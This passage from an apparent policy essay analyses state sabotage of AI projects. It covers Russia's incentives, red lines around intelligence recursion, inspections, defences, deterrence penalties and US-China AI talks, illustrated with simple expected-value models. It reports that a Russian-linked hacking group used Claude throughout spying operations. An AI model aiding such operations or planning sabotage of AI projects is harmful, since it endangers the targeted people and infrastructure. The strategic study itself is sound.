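States can also hire others to do this work. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, and said it billed Chinese security agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Russia has hired saboteurs online for its campaign in Europe. States can also buy data that criminals have already stolen. One researcher told Yee that the Tianjin data would appeal to foreign intelligence services, because probably only they could work through so much of it. Apart from the Russian sabotage, these examples all involve stolen information. The same arrangements could be used to damage a datacentre, but no public case shows a state using them against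 an AI project.

### Why Russia might have more reason to sabotage

IAPS notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a leading AI project, because it can't compete in AI any other way. Suppose, for illustration, that any rival shut out by American superintelligence would lose 100. China has a 60 per cent chance of keeping up through its own work and copying, so its expected loss is 40. Russia has a 5 per cent chance, so its expected loss is 95. An act of sabotage with a 20 per cent chance of preventing the loss would reduce the expected loss by 8 for China and 19 for Russia. If each expects to lose 10 from retaliation, China holds back and Russia goes ahead.

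Retaliation would probably hurt Russia less than China, too. The United States could answer Chinese sabotage by damaging China's AI projects, but Russia has few to lose, and Ukraine may already have disabled the best of them. Western sanctions on Russia are already severe. Russia's nuclear arsenal would also discourage a massive response. If the stability-instability paradox applies to AI, it is likely to appear in a state like Russia, with many nuclear weapons and very little AI.

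Russia may have reasons not to sabotage foreign AI projects. Tom's Hardware expects Yandex to need Chinese computing for future training if it loses its machines, which would give Russia good reason to spare Chinese projects. Russia also makes some use of American AI. A hacking group that Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence used Claude at every stage of its operations, mostly against Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The group was spying for the war in Ukraine, and Anthropic did not describe any attempt to damage an AI developer.

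### What would count as evidence for the paradox?

Much of this pressure is older than the MAIM proposal of March 2025. Ding copied Google's files in 2022 and 2023, Volt Typhoon was inside American networks by 2019, and the chip controls date from 2022. The motives are mostly familiar ones, such as profit, military advantage and preparation for a possible war. Companies from friendly countries also come under suspicion. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets from the chipmaker TSMC to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker.

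That doesn't rule out the paradox, because nuclear deterrence between the United States and China is older than the theft and denial. It may have made both governments bolder for decades, but the present record can't show that it did. Suppose an analyst thinks the paradox is as likely to be at work as not, and would expect this much theft and denial with 99 per cent probability if it is and 95 per cent if it isn't. Seeing this much should raise the analyst's confidence that the paradox is at work only from 50 to 51 per cent.

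The recent attacks on datacentres also don't establish whether nuclear deterrence prevents open attacks and leaves only smaller ones. Iran and Ukraine, which have no nuclear weapons, bombed datacentres, while the United States and China have kept to theft, planted access and denial. That difference is consistent with deterrence, but Iran and Ukraine were already at war, and so was nuclear-armed Russia when it bombed Ukrainian datacentres.

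Better evidence would have to distinguish ordinary rivalry from the two possible causes of constant sabotage described earlier, Snyder's version of the stability-instability paradox and the enforcement of red lines.

| | Ordinary rivalry | Stability-instability paradox | Enforcement of red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Whatever is worth stealing or selling | Any project whose damage helps the attacker | Projects close to an intelligence recursion |
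| If fear of nuclear escalation rises | Little change | Sabotage falls | Sabotage may continue |
| If the target stops its dangerous work | Pressure continues | Sabotage continues | Sabotage stops |

Most of the documented pressure on AI developers fits the explanation of ordinary rivalry. To support either of the other explanations, researchers would first need a series of confirmed cases in which a state damaged an AI project and gained nothing it could use or sell. They could then check whether attacks became less frequent when a crisis made nuclear war seem more likely, as the paradox implies. The most direct evidence would be records or testimony showing that officials approved sabotage because they were confident the victim would not dare to escalate.

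Governments must also have drawn red lines before there can be evidence that they are enforcing them. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that the United States has made no clear commitments about how it would respond if another state stole or sabotaged American companies' AI. They warn that rivals may decide the risk of trying is acceptable.

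## Could rules, inspection or stronger defences keep sabotage rare?

Governments could try to keep sabotage of AI projects rare by agreeing on what would provoke it, making it harder to carry out, or giving rivals less reason to attempt it. MAIM's proponents favour agreed rules, while several critics prefer stronger defences or promises of restraint. Most of these proposals aim to prevent a large attack or a war. Some could achieve that and still leave minor sabotage as common as before, or even increase it.

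### Where the red line would lie

MAIM's rules work only if each state knows which AI projects its rivals will tolerate. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone could define that limit. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves gradually, so it is hard to say at which step China should object to American progress. They call this a "salami slicing problem", because a state can make a large advance through a series of steps that are each too small to provoke a response.

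Suppose the United States approaches superintelligence in ten steps, and that China loses 3 units from reduced security at each step and 5 units from each act of sabotage. If an attack stops only one step, sabotage is never worthwhile, because China would lose 5 to avoid losing 3, so it ends up losing 30. Sabotage is clearly worthwhile if one early attack would stop all ten steps, since China would then lose 5 instead of 30. Gradual progress is therefore hardest to deter when sabotage only causes delay, as MIRI expects in its essay.

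Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a specific enough line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one anyway. They note that laws often rely on vague terms such as "reasonable", and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid even though nobody has defined exactly which attacks would bring retaliation. They do want some precision, since they think a threshold like "AGI" would be empty, and they expect regular talks between governments to reduce the uncertainty. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds another argument for vagueness, which is that a state that knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it.

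The comparison with law is weak because a court decides what was reasonable and both parties have to accept its ruling, whereas the United States and China would each judge for themselves. The power grid is a better example. Vague threats may have helped to prevent a blackout, but hackers whom American agencies link to the Chinese state have still spent years inside the networks of American energy companies. A vague line also gives a saboteur an excuse, since almost any advanced project could be called too close to it.

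### Is an intelligence recursion still a clear line?

Hendrycks and Khoja don't call it a recursion when AI merely helps people do research. A defender of the proposal, replying below Wildeford and Delaney's article, describes thousands of AIs doing all the research, probably for months, and expects rivals to notice in time to disrupt it.

This distinction was clearer in early 2025 than it is now, because AI does a growing share of the leading developers' research. Suppose AI does its part almost instantly, so only the human part takes time. If people still do half the work, research goes twice as fast as it would without AI. If they do 10 per cent, it goes ten times as fast, and if they do 1 per cent, a hundred times. Real projects would gain less, because experiments also need computing time. But a developer that kept a few people to approve each step could get most of the speed of a recursion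 without meeting its definition.

A red line based on the pace of AI research would fit the danger better than one based on datacentre size. But a rival would need to know what was happening inside the company to tell whether the line had been crossed, whereas it can see a large datacentre by satellite.

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay, raised a different problem, that a recursion might take only days or weeks and leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. They add that if the line proved too late, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier one. An earlier line would give more warning, but it would also justify sabotaging more ordinary research. Developers could cross some possible lines, such as AI doing half of a developer's research, before any government had set them.

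### Sabotage as a message

Hendrycks and Khoja write that if everything else fails to make the limits clear, early escalations "themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". This works only if the victim notices the sabotage, connects it with a particular activity and believes that the attacks will end if the activity does. Covert sabotage is meant to go unnoticed, and governments often can't tell it from an ordinary failure, so the mildest attacks would be the least reliable messages.

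An attacker could instead admit the sabotage privately. The two governments would then know what had happened and why, and could keep it from the public, much as American and Soviet officials did with the air battles over Korea. But the attacker would give up its anonymity. With the figures used earlier for a saboteur's decision, sabotage was never worthwhile when the victim was certain to identify the culprit. Private admissions would probably make sabotage rarer, but for the same reason few saboteurs would want to make them.

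The claim that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution is only partly right, because a government can't negotiate over a particular attack unless it knows who carried it out. An American government that blamed Russia for Chinese sabotage would also draw the wrong conclusion about what to stop.

Even if the victim gets the message, it may not respond as the attacker intended. Iran recognised the 2021 blackout at Natanz as sabotage within a day, and responded by enriching uranium to a higher level than it ever had before. If the victim doesn't notice the first attack, the attacker has to repeat it or try something harsher, so poor communication would lead to more sabotage.

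### Remote, open and easy to damage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to build AI datacentres far from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer bystanders and the victim would be less likely to treat it as an attack on the whole country. This would make each attack less dangerous, but it might make attacks more frequent. Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a state can make its threats of retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, because a strike there seems more likely to escalate. Moving datacentres away from cities gives up that protection. In the earlier model of a saboteur's decision, cutting the chance of war after discovery from 3 to 1 per cent was enough to make sabotage worthwhile. Remote siting could therefore produce a small version of the stability-instability paradox.

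Inspection is more promising, because it could show that a suspicious datacentre was harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on where chips are and inspections of datacentres with the help of AI. As an illustration, suppose that a government sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival's known datacentre is running a recursion. Inspectors would find one four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the probability falls to

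*0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70) = 8 per cent.*

But if the government estimates a separate 10 per cent chance of a recursion at a hidden site, its overall estimate is still 17 per cent. More thorough visits to known sites could never bring the overall figure below 10 per cent.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume edited at RAND, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely connected. To verify an agreement, inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe would rather have a "cartel" of leading states and companies make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. This wouldn't help much with a recursion, which would look like civilian research, probably at a private company.

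Inspections reveal information that is also useful for sabotage. Mueller observes that openness may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. MAIM's proponents partly want this, since they want dangerous projects to stay visible and vulnerable. But inspectors would visit harmless datacentres too, and a rival could use what it learned there in a war or a commercial dispute.

MAIM's proponents also ask states not to harden their projects too drastically. In the United States, those projects belong to private companies, which must protect themselves from criminals as well as from China. If a company left a weakness in place for the sake of stability, criminals could exploit it too. Mueller doubts that making American AI vulnerable enough to reassure anyone would be physically or politically easy, given its size and the number of companies involved.

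Hendrycks and Khoja don't think states will accept inspection without a strong reason, and they expect the threat of sabotage to provide one. If so, states would threaten each other for some time before inspections began. During that time they would know the least about which projects were dangerous, and sabotage would already have gained some legitimacy.

The proposal's rules need a line that both sides can see, inspectors with access to the research itself, and saboteurs who leave permitted projects alone. Hidden sites or gradual automation could defeat the rules. So could a country like Russia, which might gain from damaging American AI even if American projects had stayed within the rules.

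### Making sabotage fail

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the whole American AI industry more resilient, meaning better able to keep working or recover quickly after an attack. They also recommend developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is for the United States to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They take inspiration from developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

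Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues describes how a state might defend against sabotage. It can intercept attacks, hide or strengthen its facilities, keep spares, and avoid relying on any single site. Most of these measures threaten nobody, unlike a larger missile force. But a state has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can look for whichever weakness remains. Companies may also resist the cost if it slows their research.

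Mueller adds in a footnote that poor odds deter an attacker only if the attack is expensive. This is especially important for minor sabotage. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to attempt and is worth $10 million to the attacker if it succeeds. If defences reduce the chance of success from 50 to 5 per cent, the expected gain falls from $5 million to $500,000, which is less than the cost of the attempt, so the attacker gives up. But if AI reduces that cost to $10,000, the attack remains worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.1 per cent. The AI Security Institute's test, in which breaking into a simulated network cost a few hundred dollars or less, suggests that costs could fall a long way.

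Strong defences would prevent most of the damage. They might not reduce the number of attempts, and an attacker could make up for a lower success rate by trying more often. A government that counted attempted intrusions might then conclude that its rival was becoming more hostile, even though the attacks were doing less harm.

### Making sabotage costly

A state can also discourage sabotage by announcing that it will punish those responsible. Gekker and colleagues, who consulted more than 20 experts, list a national policy for deterring the theft and sabotage of AI among the ten most important steps in AI security. They recommend a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a shorter, less specific public statement. Penalties could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures. The policy is meant only to make hostile acts less frequent and less severe, so it is one of the few proposals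 that address low-level sabotage as well as a catastrophic attack.

The earlier model of a saboteur's decision shows how such a policy might help. The table raises the penalty from its original 5 and keeps the other figures the same, including the 20 per cent chance that the victim identifies the culprit. It again shows the highest chance of war after discovery at which sabotage would still be worthwhile.

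| Penalty after discovery, apart from war | Dangerous project | Harmless project |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 1.5% | never pays |
| 20 | 0.5% | never pays |
| 25 | never pays | never pays |

A moderate penalty of 10 fully protects harmless projects but leaves dangerous ones open to sabotage. The United States could therefore punish sabotage without necessarily destroying MAIM, whose proponents want rivals to attack only dangerous projects. This result depends heavily on how often the victim identifies the culprit. If that happened only 5 per cent of the time, protecting a harmless project would take a penalty of 30.

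Gekker and colleagues think the US government can usually work out who was behind a major cyberattack, but finds it harder to prove this in public. A sanction needs less public support than a war, so private confidence about who was responsible may often be enough to impose one. But sabotage that looked like a technical failure would escape punishment. They also warn that publicly calling AI systems strategic assets could draw attention to the systems' value and vulnerability. No American office is currently in charge of developing such a policy.

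### Would good defences leave only missiles?

*Against racing to AGI* describes how better defences could backfire by leaving rivals with only missiles. A state-backed project might use many AIs to find and fix its own security flaws, and better surveillance could make it hard for agents to get in. In the paper's example, a government wrongly believes its opponent is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular datacentre, perhaps because the opponent has started to hide its work. That government might consider firing on the building to keep its threat believable. According to a footnote, the danger could arise even if only some rivals could no longer sabotage effectively, because those rivals would have few other options.

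On this argument, sabotage works as a safety valve, and too little of it could be worse than too much. The same footnote contains a partial answer, which is that even states with very capable hackers have rarely done severe, well-aimed damage through cyberattacks during wars. If covert sabotage can't stop a well-funded project today, better defences wouldn't deprive rivals of a workable option.

Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons. If so, a rival might have to accept a well-protected AI industry, as the United States accepted China's nuclear weapons. His argument is less convincing for a training run that depends on a few enormous sites. If AI advances as gradually as Mazarr expects, no single project would look worth a war. But if AI were already recursively improving itself and its owners had made it immune to sabotage, the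 fear in *Against racing to AGI* would be reasonable.

A state could try to avoid this by defending ordinary datacentres heavily and leaving its largest training sites more exposed. That would reduce low-level sabotage while still letting rivals covertly sabotage the projects they fear most. But companies have an incentive to protect their largest sites and newest models most, because those are the most expensive to lose. The same computers can serve customers one month and train a new model the next, so the state would have to keep changing what it protected.

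Of the three approaches, stronger defences would probably do the most to reduce the harm from everyday sabotage, and a state can start building them without its rivals' agreement. They require companies willing to pay for them and investigators who can identify attackers. They would be less effective if attacks were very cheap, and they could be dangerous if they protected a project in which AI systems were developing more capable AI on their own.

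### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and begin with areas where their interests overlap, such as keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. He also calls for better intelligence, continued investment in AI so that neither side falls far behind, and above all resilience. He doesn't expect promises to be enough on their own, because the two countries trust each other too little.

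Covert sabotage could break such a promise without anyone knowing, whereas a missile strike would break it openly. Restraint between rivals who expect to deal with each other again depends on each believing that cheating would be discovered, so the promise would be weakest against the mildest attacks, which are the hardest to detect. The need for better intelligence adds a further problem, because an intruder monitoring a company's progress from inside its network may look exactly like one preparing sabotage. Each government would have to decide how much of this spying the promise allowed.

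A promise not to sabotage AI projects could still make getting caught more damaging. Under MAIM, a state that sabotaged a rival's project could say it was enforcing a known rule, but a state that had made this promise would have to deny the attack or admit to breaking its word. Other countries might also find it easier to support sanctions against it.

### Promising not to dominate

Patell and Guest (2026) address the motive for an attack in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They aim to avert a preventive war and don't discuss low-level sabotage.

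In one model, State A may soon gain a decisive advantage. It is either restrained or aggressive, and State B can't tell which. State A sends a costly signal of restraint, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If State B doesn't attack, State A gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose that each side would lose 50 in a war, and that exploiting the advantage would be worth 200 to an aggressive State A and nothing to a restrained one. If State A simply spends money to show good faith, a restrained government would pay up to 50 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 250, because it would avoid the war and also gain 200 later. State B can't tell from the spending which kind of government it faces, because an aggressive government would pay any amount that a restrained one would.

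A penalty that State A faces only if it exploits its advantage works better. With these figures, a penalty of at least 200 would hold back even an aggressive government. But a penalty that large is hard to find. A government that no longer needs other countries may care little about damage to its reputation, and one whose economy AI has transformed may care little about money.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Like MAIM, this would give another country the power to disable American AI, but only a broken promise would trigger the damage, whereas under MAIM progress alone might do so. They also consider weapons that can't fire first and AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty.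 Rivals would have to verify that these limits were real, and that no other weapons or AI systems existed without them. Patell and Guest describe the most ambitious of these ideas as speculative.

Governments can also change. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government has become aggressive by the time it gains its advantage, *c* the cost of a preventive war to State B, and *V* what State B would lose if State A exploited the advantage. If the penalty is too small to hold back an aggressive government, State B refrains from war only if

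*p ≤ c/V.*

If *c* is 50 and *V* is 100, State B stays at peace as long as it puts the chance of aggression at 50 per cent or less. Reassurance doesn't have to be very good to prevent a war, because wars do so much damage.

State B would lose much less from sabotage than from war. Suppose that sabotage would set it back by 2, including the risk of retaliation, and has a 50 per cent chance of preventing the loss of 100. Sabotage is then worthwhile whenever 0.5 × *p* × 100 is more than 2, or *p* is above 4 per cent. If State B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of aggression, it won't start a war but it will commit sabotage. Promises of restraint could therefore succeed at the task that Patell and Guest set while barely reducing low-level sabotage.

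Restraint would achieve more if combined with penalties and better defences. If these raised the cost of sabotage from 2 to 10, State B would attack only if it thought the chance of aggression was above 20 per cent. At the same 10 per cent estimate, it would then choose neither war nor sabotage.

American presidents must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but in extraordinary circumstances they can inform only eight senior members of Congress, and they can sometimes delay notification. Patell and Guest propose tightening these exceptions so that Congress has more chance to object to a secret first strike. The same change could discourage a president from approving careless sabotage. It would do less to reassure China, whose officials couldn't see what Congress had learned in secret.

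### What the United States and China have discussed

The United States and China have started to discuss AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

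The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. None of these reported commitments mentions sabotage of AI projects, and a person taking part in military decisions could still order it.

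The incident channel could be the most relevant to sabotage, depending on which incidents the two governments use it for. If an American training run failed, officials could use the channel to ask whether China was responsible. A denial wouldn't tell them much, because China would probably deny responsibility either way. The channel would be more useful after an attack by someone else, since an innocent government would want to help find the culprit and could offer evidence. Either government could also use the channel to warn the other about a dangerous accident before the other mistook it for an attack.

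China's phrase about human control might also be the start of a shared red line, because a fully autonomous recursion would plainly violate it. The two governments would first have to agree on how much control people must keep. Otherwise, either could claim to comply by having a few researchers approve work that AI had done almost entirely alone.
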